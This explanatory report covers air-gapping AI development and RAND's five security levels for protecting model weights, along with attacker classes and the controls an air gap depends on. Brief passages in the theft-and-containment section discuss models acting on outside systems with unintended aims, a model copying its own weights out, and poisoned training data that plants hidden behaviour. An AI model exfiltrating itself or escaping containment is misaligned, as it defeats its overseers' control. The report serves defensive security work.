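# Air gapping AI development: what it requires and the security levels on the way

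## What is an air gap, and what would an AI company put behind one?

An air gap is the absence of any physical connection between two computer systems, so data gets from one to the other only when a person deliberately moves it. Armed forces and intelligence services keep classified networks behind air gaps. Some people who work on AI security want AI companies to be able to do the same with their most capable models, and above all with the weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for the highest of five security levels that the research institute RAND defined in 2024, and an air-gapped network is the centre of its design.

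Another, newer reason for isolation is that models now operate computers, and a model with a network connection can act on machines that belong to other people. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to cut live internet access from parts of their development work, a change that has more to do with this risk than with theft.

The usual definition of an air gap comes from *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007). The systems have no physical connection, and any logical connection between them is not automated, so data crosses "only manually, under human control". Shirey's example is a person carrying a disk between two computers on opposite sides of a room. The US Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS, 2015) copied the wording unchanged into a glossary that applies to federal agencies and their contractors. The public *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards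 and Technology (NIST) draws on the 2022 edition of the CNSS glossary, but NIST warns readers not to treat the entries in its *Glossary* as official or preferred definitions for any particular industry.

"Not connected physically" can suggest that only cables are ruled out, not radio links. On a mailing list of the CA/Browser Forum, which sets rules for companies that issue website certificates, Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, replied to a colleague, Ben Wilson, who had suggested adding "or wirelessly". The trade definition in TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* already rules out both kinds of link, and any sensible reading of the older definition should too.

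The term has a second official use in NIST's *logical perimeter* entry, which comes from CNSS. There, an "air gap" is the place where an appropriate authority reviews a system's output before it goes any further. Both uses put a human decision between the two sides, but only the second includes a check on the contents. Under Shirey's definition, a person may carry any amount of data across on a disk, in either direction, without looking at it.

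### Four weaker arrangements

Most company networks sit behind a firewall, which NIST defines as a device or program that controls traffic between networks with differing security postures. Traffic still crosses the firewall automatically. A typical firewall blocks connections started from outside the network and permits most of those started from inside, so an intruder who has taken over one office computer can often send data out the same way an employee would upload a video.

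A stricter network blocks every connection by default, except those on a short list, such as one to a repository of software packages. This leaves an attacker far fewer routes, but data still flows automatically to and from each permitted destination, so the safety of each connection depends on what the machine at the other end does with requests. If that machine fetches other web pages on demand, or lets users post text that anyone can read, an attacker can use it to reach the rest of the internet.

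NIST's *Data Diode* entry covers any device that lets data travel in one direction only. Ordinary network protocols rely on replies, so a working product needs more than a data diode. NIST's *unidirectional gateway* entry describes a combination of hardware that physically cannot return anything to the source network and software that imitates the servers each side would normally connect to. A one-way link fails both of Shirey's conditions, because there is a physical connection and the transfer is automatic.

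A data diode is weaker than an air gap by definition, but not always in practice. A diode that points inwards lets training data enter and prevents the weights from leaving over that link. An air gap that staff cross with disks in both directions may give a thief more opportunities to steal the weights. A diode that points outwards can pass logs to a monitoring team while preventing outsiders from sending commands back, but it does not stop a thief from sending out a weights file.

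A sandbox without internet access, running on a cluster that is online, is the arrangement most easily mistaken for an air gap. A sandbox is an isolated virtual computer in which a model's actions take place. The physical machine it runs on has a network connection, and only software and configuration keep the sandbox from using it. One wrong setting, or one flaw in the isolation software, gives the program in the sandbox whatever access the physical machine has.

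### The parts of an AI development system

AI companies publish little about their internal networks, but the work fixes much of what each part has to send and receive.

The training cluster is a hall full of accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of training and running models, which exchange intermediate results for weeks or months. Nearly all of this traffic stays inside the cluster. Training data, software updates and logins from engineers who work elsewhere come in across the boundary, and logs and progress figures go out so those engineers can monitor training. People could do all of this from inside the boundary or by carrying storage media across it, so the cluster is, at least in principle, a good candidate for an air gap.

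The training software periodically saves the current weights to storage. The company then makes more copies, because several teams need the model for tests and further training, and it must also be in the data centres that serve customers. In *Security*, a 2025 talk, Thiergart, who co-leads the group behind the draft standard, said that researchers sometimes kept weights on their laptops too, a practice she expected companies to scale back. Thiergart and colleagues list training, inference (running the model to produce answers), fine-tuning, and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) as work that needs direct access to the weights. Most other work can be done without it.

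Engineers writing research code build on public open-source software and constantly download new versions of it, so a lot of traffic comes in, but the company's own methods should never leave. Thiergart called these algorithmic secrets much harder to secure than weights, since a couple of lines of code may be enough to speed up a rival's research. An air gap doesn't stop a person from memorising a couple of lines.

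Incoming data consists of web pages, licensed collections, and examples and ratings from paid contractors. It only needs to travel one way, so an inward diode suits it well. An attacker can plant material in this data that teaches a model some hidden behaviour, so Thiergart and colleagues would hold all external data in a staging area until automated detection and human review have cleared it. They concede that reliably detecting such material is an unsolved research problem.

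The sandboxes are for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the task is to repair a piece of software, the model needs a computer to do it on, and a large training run may use thousands of sandboxes at once. The model's weights stay outside the sandbox, on the accelerators that run the model, and commands and results pass between the two as text. Many tasks call for software packages, documentation or a web search, so a developer who wants realistic practice may provide a live connection, perhaps through a filter. This is the one part of the system where the model itself communicates with other people's servers, and no human decides on the individual requests.

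Researchers use their computers for email, video calls and web browsing, and often connect to the training cluster from the same computer. An attacker who controls that computer can try anything the researcher has permission to do. If the cluster is behind an air gap, the researcher needs a second computer on the inside network, in a room dedicated to that network.

The servers that answer customers are the hardest case because they exchange requests and answers over the internet and need a full copy of the weights to do so. A company that sells access to a model can therefore isolate the place where it trained the model, but not every copy of the weights. A rival can also use the answers to train an imitation, and Thiergart and colleagues count outputs among the assets that need protection. Their air-gapped network covers development, training and internal use. In 2025 Thiergart still listed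 it as an open question whether inference could continue at all at the highest security level. The problem is somewhat smaller in the draft's main use case, a company that is close to automating its own AI research and gets more value from using its best models internally than from selling access to them.

### How large a weights file is

A model in storage is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and the size of the file follows from simple multiplication:

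file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is a convenient example because its weights are public. Mistral (2026) gives a total of 1.05 trillion parameters. At 2 bytes each, as in the common BF16 number format, the weights take up about 2.1 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized portable drive. The time needed to copy them out over a network depends on the connection's speed, which a company can deliberately limit.

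Mistral also gives a much smaller number for Large 4, 52 billion active parameters, but this understates the size of a working copy. Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it contains many sub-networks and uses only some of them for each piece of text. The selection changes from one piece to the next, so a working copy has to include them all. The memory figures for older models in Mistral's *Model weights* support this. Mixtral 8x22B uses only 39.1 billion of its 140.6 billion parameters at a time, but it needs at least 300 gigabytes of GPU memory. At two bytes per parameter, the full set would take up 281 gigabytes, compared with 78 for the active parameters alone.

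The other factor, bytes per parameter, is a choice. Mistral's 12-billion-parameter Nemo model needs 28 gigabytes of memory in BF16 and 16 in FP8, a format that uses one byte per parameter. The 12-gigabyte difference is one byte for each parameter, and the other 4 gigabytes in each case are presumably working space. Mistral offers Large 3, the predecessor of Large 4, in both formats and in a four-bit one. Large 4 would shrink to about 1.05 terabytes at one byte per parameter and to a little over half a terabyte at four bits. Lower precision can reduce quality somewhat, but a thief might well accept that for a file a quarter of the size. Files saved in mid-training are often several times larger than the weights alone because they include data for resuming the run, which a thief who only wants to use the model can leave behind.

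### Theft and containment

Isolation has two purposes. The first is to stop outsiders or staff from stealing the model's weights. Thiergart points out that a developer whose weights are stolen loses much more than the money spent on training, because whoever has the file can remove the safety training, and the developer can no longer control who uses the model or for what. The second purpose is containment, which means preventing a model from acting on outside systems, whether through error, a badly designed task or aims its developers never intended.

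A measure that protects the weights from theft may do nothing to contain the model. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the accelerators, so a thief who copies the disks or takes over the computer that hosts the chips gets unreadable data. But the model still runs as usual, and if its sandbox has an internet connection, it can still attack a third party's server.

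Suppose instead that the company disconnects every sandbox from the internet and gives the models stored copies of web pages. If the isolation holds, a model in training can't reach any outside system. But employees still access the weights' storage from ordinary laptops, so a thief with an employee's password can still copy the weights.

The amounts of data also differ. If Mistral Large 4 were secret, stealing it would mean moving between half a terabyte and two terabytes, while an attack on a website may take a few hundred bytes. A cap on outbound data can therefore seriously hinder the theft but hardly affect the attack. The company's purpose may even affect how the building should be constructed. Thiergart and colleagues would apply one selection of the US construction rules for intelligence facilities if the worry is stolen weights and keys, and possibly a different one if the company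 also worries about sabotage and models that act on their own.

The purposes overlap when a model tries to copy its own weights to an outside machine. Thiergart and colleagues class this theft by the model as a distinct form of insider threat. They expect defences against hostile states to cover much of it, and the first version of their draft contains no measures specific to misaligned models. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that no system could hold a superintelligent model indefinitely, but she still argued for strong containment because it would allow time to find something better.

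## What are the five security levels, and where does the air gap come in?

The five levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which sets out what a company would need to do to protect its weights from increasingly strong attackers. Only the highest level, SL5, requires a full air gap, with an exception for models in production use. At SL3, an isolated network is already one of three ways to let researchers work directly with the weights, and at SL4 the company has to isolate the machines that store them.

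RAND's scale covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, not containment of the model, so a company could do well on it and still give a model in training a live internet connection.

### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight in security. The others were government security staff, security specialists from industry, independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats.

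RAND compiled 38 ways to steal weights, which it calls attack vectors, from the interviews and published cases. It included a method if it found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for real cases that remain secret. Many of the methods are mundane. The attackers who broke into the password manager LastPass started with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix came out. Others are extreme, such as a military takeover of a site. An air gap does little to prevent most of the twelve that fall under physical access or human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired. The list also includes digital access to air-gapped networks, so RAND clearly didn't regard an air gap as a complete defense.

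The experts then rated each method's feasibility from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each of five classes of attacker. RAND asked them to imagine a single operation against an average technology company with ordinary security. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of single scores, so RAND describes the results as a rough centre of opinion rather than calculated averages.

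Under a simple rule, a defence belongs in the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on the method the defence is meant to stop. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for at least one of the two strongest, so by this rule the defences against them first appear at SL4 or SL5. RAND then adjusted the lists over several rounds with the experts, partly to add overlapping defences in case one fails.

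### The five attackers

RAND calls the classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defines each by the people, time and money behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | What they start with | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
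| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools and servers | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's legitimate access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
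| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues is meant to stop an attacker with the same resources: about 1,000 experts, years of work and up to $1 billion.

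The classes describe operations rather than the groups behind them, so the same intelligence service may run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another, depending on how badly it wants the weights. RAND estimates that the top states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only the handful that matter most to them. Whether a company needs SL4 or SL5 therefore depends partly on how valuable a foreign government thinks its model is, which the company can only guess.

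OC3 includes both a ten-person criminal group and a single employee who has little money but already has the necessary access. RAND groups them together because a robust defence against either requires a comparable investment, although the two defences only partly overlap.

The budgets also understate what a state can do, because they cover only the operation itself. An intelligence service that has already found a secret flaw in widely used software can exploit it again at little extra cost. RAND warns against judging a system's security by what it would cost to break in from scratch.

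### What each level adds

Each security level corresponds to the attacker class with the same number. RAND defines the first four levels as systems that can "likely" stop their attacker, or at least most of its operations. It defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 also has everything from the three levels below. The table lists some of what each level adds.

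| Level | Storage and access | Network isolation | Hardware | Staff | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Basic encryption; access only for relevant groups, with a log | Commercial firewall | Modern processors with built-in protections | Security training for new employees | Internal review at least once a year |
| SL2 | Servers only, no laptops; hardware security keys for sensitive access | Separate guest network; sensitive access only from the internal network or an encrypted link to it | An overview of every device on the network | Regular training and mock phishing | Outside penetration test; rewards for reported flaws |
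| SL3 | A few central locations; restricted interfaces to the weights | Isolated network as one of three options for work with the weights | Separate machines for weights; vetted suppliers | Background checks; insider threat programme | Elite outside team that also simulates insiders |
| SL4 | Encryption of weights during use | Isolated weight storage; output limits in hardware | Audited hardware; special hardware at every external interface | Occasional integrity tests; vetting of investors | Repeated attempts to extract the weights |
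| SL5 | Supervised access for everyone; no way to recover lost keys | Completely isolated network, except for production use | Formal verification of key components; most communication disabled in hardware | Personal protection for executives and staff who handle sensitive material | Active search for unknown flaws |

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of practices that any careful technology company would recognise. They have to be applied everywhere, because a single forgotten copy of the weights can defeat the other protections. At SL2 the security team has to search the network for copies that break the rules, or make it technically impossible to create them. A company whose researchers keep weights on their laptops, as Thiergart said some did, falls short of SL2. RAND points out that SL2 doesn't address insiders at all, although they are one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

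Insiders are the main reason for the changes at SL3. Authorised staff may no longer read the weights directly, because anyone who can read the file can copy it. RAND notes that this rules out many existing research workflows, including popular debugging and interpretability software, because they give full access. Any change to sensitive code needs approval from at least two people, and employees with access to the weights go through extensive screening every six months. Guards search the premises for intruders perhaps every hour and for unauthorised devices perhaps once a month. Such a device can be inexpensive and look ordinary, like the $180 USB cable RAND mentions, which can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

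At SL4 the company stops relying on software or general-purpose hardware for its most critical protections. Software can contain flaws that only a state knows about, so the most important limits have to be built into dedicated devices. At this level RAND also introduces confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. The weight storage needs protection from eavesdropping and from the simplest attacks that read a machine's electromagnetic emissions. The security team must also be able to refuse compromises that other departments ask for.

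SL5 requires protection equivalent to the US government's requirements for Top Secret intelligence in specially controlled compartments. Software and hardware may come only from the company itself or from extremely reliable suppliers. Security takes clear priority over keeping systems running, so even if a critical production system breaks down, engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network to find the fault.

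RAND calls for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, which gives a rough idea of how much the requirements increase from level to level.

### From an isolated room to an isolated network

At SL3 a company can choose among three ways to let people work with the weights, and may use different ones for different tasks. One is a restricted interface that the security team has reviewed. For reinforcement learning, for instance, researchers could send data through the model and send corrections back without seeing the weights. The review has to be thorough, because an employee could get all the weights by repeatedly running a function that returns just one. Another is to let researchers run any code on a server that can send out only a small amount of data.

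The third option is an isolated computer or network. Engineers may run any code on it and see unlimited results, provided it has no network connection to anything else, its USB, Bluetooth and other external connections are off, and no electronic storage enters or leaves the room. This already meets Shirey's definition of an air gap and is stricter, since nobody may carry a disk across. RAND suggests limiting this kind of access to 50 people, compared with 100 for the server with capped output, and letting only 20 people copy the weights.

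RAND considers the isolated network promising for the most flexible kinds of research, but more expensive than the alternatives and harder to scale. The approach also depends on people being unable to take much out in their heads or on paper. This is almost certainly true for weights, since the half-terabyte version of Mistral Large 4 would fill more than 150 million pages at 3,000 characters a page. RAND is less sure that guards will always be able to keep digital devices out of the room, as these become harder to spot.

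At SL4, isolation becomes mandatory for the place where the company stores the weights, though this doesn't necessarily mean an air gap. The same benchmark includes hardware limits on how fast data can leave, which would be pointless if the storage had no connection to anything. Software alone can't raise those limits.

RAND requires a completely isolated network, "disconnected from the external world", only at SL5. Transfer rules have to be strict enough that even people with approved access can't take large amounts of data out of the room. But the benchmark also lists a "strict limitation" of external connections to this network, which isn't quite the same as having none. A company could probably cite that wording to justify claiming SL5 while keeping one tightly controlled link.

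Production use is a larger exception. In 2024 RAND thought more research was needed before a company could serve customers at SL5. It recommended a device similar to a hardware security module, a sealed unit that uses a secret key on request but never reveals it. The AI equivalent would hold the weights and release only the model's answers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for trained models, with data diodes between strictly separated parts. Such a service would be very well protected but not air-gapped, because it would use diodes instead of a complete break.

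### How long SL4 and SL5 would take

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable, and thought a company would probably need help from the national security community to put all the measures in place. It gave five years as an example of how long the critical defences against the most capable attackers might take to develop and deploy, which would mean 2029 for a company that began in 2024. RAND was unsure whether anyone would do the work without outside encouragement.

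The five-year figure is only an illustration, but there are good reasons to expect SL4 and SL5 to take a long time to reach. Hardware protections at SL4 may require companies to set up their data centres differently. Confidential computing, which the experts overwhelmingly supported, was not ready for production use in mid-2024, although RAND expected it to become feasible soon. RAND says it avoided measures that would need novel research or whose feasibility is unknown, so the obstacles at SL5 should mostly be engineering, construction and organisation.

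RAND thought companies could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year. These include moving all copies of the weights to a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. RAND also wanted companies to start soon on projects that would take longer, such as isolated networks for training and research. It generally advises companies to finish one level before they invest in the next, but a company that has to move up several levels within a few years should start the slowest measures early and work on them in parallel.

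### How reliable the levels are

RAND calls the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and offers them as information for security teams. It did not test them by building a system to the SL4 specification and having a skilled team attack it. The claim that SL4 would probably stop an OC4 attacker rests on expert judgement, which is least reliable in the cases where an air gap matters most.

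The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. At SL3 they differed over details, such as whether the whole benchmark should be slightly stricter or looser. At SL4 and SL5 they disagreed fundamentally. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation, and SL5 is a compromise between these views. If the first group is right, an air gap is an unnecessary expense, and if the second is right, it won't stop a determined state from stealing the weights.

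Experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or impractical. RAND also found more agreement on which measures belong in a level than on which of them improve security most, so it can't tell a company with a limited budget exactly what to buy first.

Evidence about strong attackers is thin, and this is hard to fix. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top state operations they knew of had never become public, so a list based on known attacks will understate what states can do. RAND assumed that the thief is a foreign state working in secret. A company would find it much harder to protect itself from its own government if that government were willing to use its powers against it.

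The benchmarks are more useful for showing that a company is not secure than for showing that it is. If a company lacks many of the SL3 measures and has nothing equivalent in their place, we can reasonably conclude that a criminal group or an employee could steal its weights. But a company can meet every benchmark and still have a flaw nobody has noticed. Strength in one area also doesn't make up for weakness in another, so a company with an air gap is not at SL5 if its staff vetting only meets the SL2 standard.

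### The Defense Department's scale for cloud services

The US Defense Department has a different scale, which classifies cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they hold. Impact Level 2 is for public and other low-sensitivity information. Level 4 covers unclassified information that the government still has to control, and Level 5 covers the more sensitive part of it, along with unclassified national security systems. Level 6, or IL6, is for classified information up to Secret. The department has merged Levels 1 and 3 into the levels above them.

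To meet one of these compliance levels, a cloud provider has to implement a specified list of controls. Assessors examine the evidence, and the department decides whether to authorise the service. At IL6, the service runs on separate infrastructure and connects to the department's classified network, not the public internet. Cleared users at many sites can still reach it, so isolating a service from the internet doesn't require everyone to work in one building.

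Thiergart and colleagues base their draft standard on the impact levels up to IL6, so it uses controls that providers already know how to implement and auditors know how to check. IL6 is not enough for SL5, however, because it stops at Secret, while RAND's benchmark for SL5 refers to Top Secret. Authorisation also shows that a provider has the required controls, but does not show that they would stop 1,000 experts with $1 billion.

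### Why ideas are harder to isolate than a file

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's scale from weights to what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. They consulted 20 experts, mainly through a workshop in May 2025, and kept the same five classes of attacker. They list 44 attack vectors, most carried over from 2024. Six apply specifically to ideas, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing a researcher into conversation, and learning from former employees.

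The five insight levels are in addition to the levels for weights. A company first needs suitable protection for its models, partly because a stolen model can reveal some of the methods used to build it. But the two levels don't have to match. A company might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights.

Weights are a large file that a company can keep in a few known places, but an idea may exist in code, design documents, management slides and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Engineers also need to know a technique to apply it, whereas most of them can use a model without reading its weights. And a valuable idea can be tiny. Workshop participants said that the attention mechanism, on which modern language models are based, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

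Air gaps come in at a lower level for ideas than for weights. At insight level 4, the benchmark includes air-gapped production networks for work on protected ideas, shielded rooms, and a ban on AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems. At level 5, the most sensitive ideas stay on completely isolated networks and are worked on only at approved secure locations. Because people carry ideas home with them, the rules also extend to their private lives. Level 4 has strict policies on foreign travel and a duty to report certain relationships, and level 5 adds living quarters on site. Even so, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that completely isolating ideas would be extremely difficult and may be infeasible.

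To keep one spy or careless employee from giving everything away, the security levels rely mainly on dividing up knowledge. At level 2, researchers informally share sensitive work only with those who need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and level 4 separates the compartments with encryption. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments. This rule seriously handicaps AI research, where progress often depends on someone combining ideas from several areas.

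The experts disagreed about the more drastic physical measures. Those with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, while those from the intelligence world mostly thought a company couldn't keep out a state without them. The answer may depend on how long an idea stays valuable. Some ideas give a company an advantage for only a few weeks before a competitor discovers them too, and an isolated facility that takes years to build won't protect those. Such a facility makes more sense for a method the company expects to use for several generations of models.

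## Which controls must work before an air gap adds protection?

An air gap protects only the copies of the weights behind it, and only if the people and programs inside don't carry them out. A company therefore has to know where all its copies are and control who can read them before it gains much from disconnecting anything. Otherwise it may pay for an isolated training cluster and still leave open the easiest way to steal the model. RAND introduces most of these controls at SL2 or SL3, well below the level at which it requires a completely isolated network.

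### Finding the copies and moving them

RAND counts exploiting extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as a separate attack method. Some copies are deliberate, such as backups. Others are files left over from training or temporary copies that a researcher forgot to delete, and the security team may not know they exist. Organizations outside AI have the same problem. A thief stole a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop, which held personal data on 17.5 million people, and attackers got Uber's user data through backups in a less secure environment.

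The remedy starts with an inventory of every place where weights exist. The training software writes its files to known storage systems, so the team can begin there and then search the rest of the network for files that match the weights in size and structure. A network search misses switched-off laptops and disks in drawers, which someone has to look for in person. If the company also wants to contain the model, the inventory needs to include every machine that runs it and each machine's connections.

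The company then moves the copies to a few systems that it can monitor. At SL2 researchers may still copy weights to another server, provided the new copy gets the same protections. At SL3 the weights are kept in only a few centrally managed locations, perhaps one each for training, research and customer service, and staff can't simply add another. RAND calls this centralisation "a prerequisite for many other forms of security and control". A rule about who may read the weights gives little protection if forty servers each hold a copy and each have their own administrator.

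### An isolated cluster and a forgotten copy

Suppose a company is training a secret model the size of Mistral Large 4. In week six, a researcher puts a four-bit copy of the current weights on a test server in the office network to track down a fault. In week eight, the company disconnects the training cluster from every other network and has staff work on it from a guarded room, but nobody remembers the copy on the test server.

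An attacker emails the researcher a link to a fake login page, collects the password and signs in to the test server. The file is a little over half a terabyte, which takes about 70 minutes to copy over an otherwise idle one-gigabit connection. The attacker never touches the cluster, so nothing unusual appears in its logs.

The air gap still keeps later models from the attacker, who gets only the week-six model, and it prevents outsiders from tampering with the run over a network. But if training was nearly finished by week six, the company has lost almost everything it wanted to protect. Containment is incomplete for the same reason. The model on the cluster can't reach anyone's website, but the copy on the test server can reach one if a colleague runs it there with tools and an internet connection.

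A thief may steal a researcher's laptop that holds a copy of the model. Disk encryption helps if the laptop is off, but not if malicious software is running while the researcher is logged in. Deleting a stray copy doesn't undo an earlier theft, so the company needs logs that show whether anyone has read the copy. Without them, it can't know whether the model behind its air gap is still secret.

An air gap may make stray copies more common. If every experiment will require a trip to a guarded room, researchers have a reason to take a copy out before the company disconnects the cluster. This is an inference, but it is a good reason to enforce the ban on private copies first.

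Thiergart's remark about weights on laptops dates from May 2025, and newer evidence is indirect. In December 2026, Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* repeated a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed sources, that both companies were at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report. If it is right, the copies on laptops should be gone, because SL2 forbids them. A company just below SL3 could still have a copy on a test server.

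### Fewer readers and stronger logins

Anyone who can read the weights inside the air gap might take them out, which is why RAND caps their number at SL3. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of helping a thief, whether for money, under threat or by mistake. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* people does so is

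1 − 0.999ⁿ

This comes to about 63% for 1,000 people and 5% for 50. Nobody knows the real rate, and it surely differs from person to person, but cutting the number of readers lowers the risk whatever the rate is.

Access limits apply to programs as well as people. At SL3, no outside company's service may have access to the weights, and staff permissions expire unless someone renews them. Emergency accounts are easy to overlook. Experts told RAND that even in systems with several layers of defence, certain people in operations or legal departments may have "break glass" access to all the relevant encryption keys. An air gap does not limit what these people can do with that access once they are in the room.

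None of these limits work unless the system can reliably tell people apart. Many companies ask for a password and a code from a text message or an app, but an attacker can collect both through a fake login page and enter them on the real one. RAND mentions a criminal service that gets past such codes for $400 a month. A hardware key, a small device that plugs into the employee's computer, prevents this. It answers a cryptographic challenge tied to the genuine site's address, so a fake page receives nothing it can use. At SL2, employees have to use the key for every sensitive action, or at least whenever more than about a minute has passed since they last used it.

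An air gap makes a stolen password less useful to an outsider, who has nowhere to enter it, but an employee inside can still use it. An employee who knows a colleague's password can request a copy of the weights under one name and approve it under the other, and the logs will attribute one of those actions to the wrong person.

### Two approvals, and only reviewed code

Two-person approval means that the system blocks a sensitive action until a second authorised person confirms it. At SL3, every change to sensitive code needs this approval. Several people, including a senior executive, must be involved in making another full copy of the weights, and they also set the number of copies in advance. RAND stresses that there must be no way around the rule, such as a "force submit" option or direct access to the files.

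For an air-gapped network, carrying storage across the boundary has to require a second person's approval, because otherwise a single employee could defeat the air gap. Attackers may also try to provoke an exception. RAND describes how they could disrupt a critical service, hoping that staff rushing to repair it will connect debugging equipment to a system that should stay isolated. A second approver who isn't responsible for the repair is probably more likely to refuse.

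Two approvals don't help if an attacker controls the computers of two employees. At SL4, RAND therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours before anyone can approve a change to the code that gives access to the weights. An attacker then can't propose and approve the change overnight, and other staff have time to notice it.

An isolated cluster also needs new software, which runs on the same machines as the weights. With code signing, the company attaches a cryptographic signature to each program that reviewers have approved. The cluster's machines run only programs with a valid signature, and changing a single byte of a program invalidates its signature. Without this check, an attacker doesn't need a connection to the cluster, because staff may carry in a malicious program.

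Attackers once replaced a component of the pre-release version of PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit, with a malicious package that extracted sensitive data from the computers that installed it. Behind an air gap, the package couldn't have sent any data to the attackers over the internet. It could still have damaged a model, or hidden pieces of its weights in files that staff later carried out.

A signature shows who approved a program, not whether it is safe. Attackers have repeatedly stolen or abused Microsoft's signing keys, and reviewers miss problems. RAND doesn't ask for a strict list of permitted programs until SL4. It thinks popular machine-learning platforms probably wouldn't pass a strict review because they depend on so much other code. A company that can't wait for a fully reviewed replacement should assume that some program on the isolated network may be malicious, and check everything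 that leaves the network.

### Updates behind an air gap

At SL3, employees' devices must install critical security updates within two days and production systems within seven, and a machine that misses its deadline loses access. On an ordinary network, most of this happens automatically. On an isolated network, someone has to fetch each update, check it and carry it in, so operators may be tempted to delay updates because they assume no attacker can reach the machines.

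The record of attacks on air-gapped networks suggests that they still need patching. RAND cites a study by the security company ESET of 17 malware frameworks that used USB devices to get into such networks. Almost half exploited a software flaw to start automatically when someone plugged the device in. Patching removes known flaws, which are much cheaper for attackers to use, but it can't fix flaws that only the attacker knows about.

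The longer reviewers hold an update to check that it isn't malicious, the longer the flaw it fixes stays open. A company that wants to meet a seven-day deadline behind an air gap needs a permanent team to review and install updates, and should practise the procedure before it disconnects the network.

### Logs and insiders

At SL2 the company records every sensitive interaction in a log where no one can edit existing entries. SL3 adds automatic alerts for unusual behaviour, and staff who read samples of the traffic. At SL4 the logs may pass through a data diode to a separate isolated network, so an intruder who has taken over the cluster can't rewrite them. Some companies also plant decoys, such as a fake weights file that triggers an alert when anyone opens it, though many of RAND's experts considered these ineffective.

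An isolated network needs monitoring partly because the isolation can fail. Many operators of Secret and Top Secret networks run software that tries to reach the internet from the inside, to check that it can't. One expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred about 300 times a year on such networks. A company that doesn't run such tests could believe it has an air gap after someone has connected the network to another one by mistake.

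Logs can show that an engineer copied 40 gigabytes to a disk, but they rarely show why. An insider threat programme adds background checks, training and a way for employees to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data out of their organisations. In almost 40% of cases, other people had noticed concerning or changed behaviour before the arrest. A reporting channel is cheap, so it is worth having even if it misses most thieves.

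Spies can also recruit people who would never knowingly help a foreign state. They may pose as campaigners for openness to an employee who thinks the company is too secretive, or as opponents of fast AI progress to one who wants to slow it down. An air gap makes employees more attractive targets because it closes many of the routes that don't depend on them. A large share of insider risk also comes from well-meaning people who make mistakes.

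### Tests by independent attackers

Outside testing begins at SL2. At SL3, an elite team from outside the company receives the system's design, its code and an employee's login so it can act as a disgruntled insider. Testers examine each independent layer of defence separately, and RAND counts the failure of one as a failure of the whole system. For an air-gapped network, this means that in one test they start with a login on the inside and try to get data out. In another, they assume someone has connected a cable by mistake and check whether the other controls still protect the weights.

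Commercial testers can only partly imitate a state attacker. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the RAND report's first author, Nevo, proposes that US intelligence and military agencies attack strategically important AI systems every quarter. The agencies would use secret software flaws, break-ins and insiders' logins, and companies would have to fix critical problems quickly.

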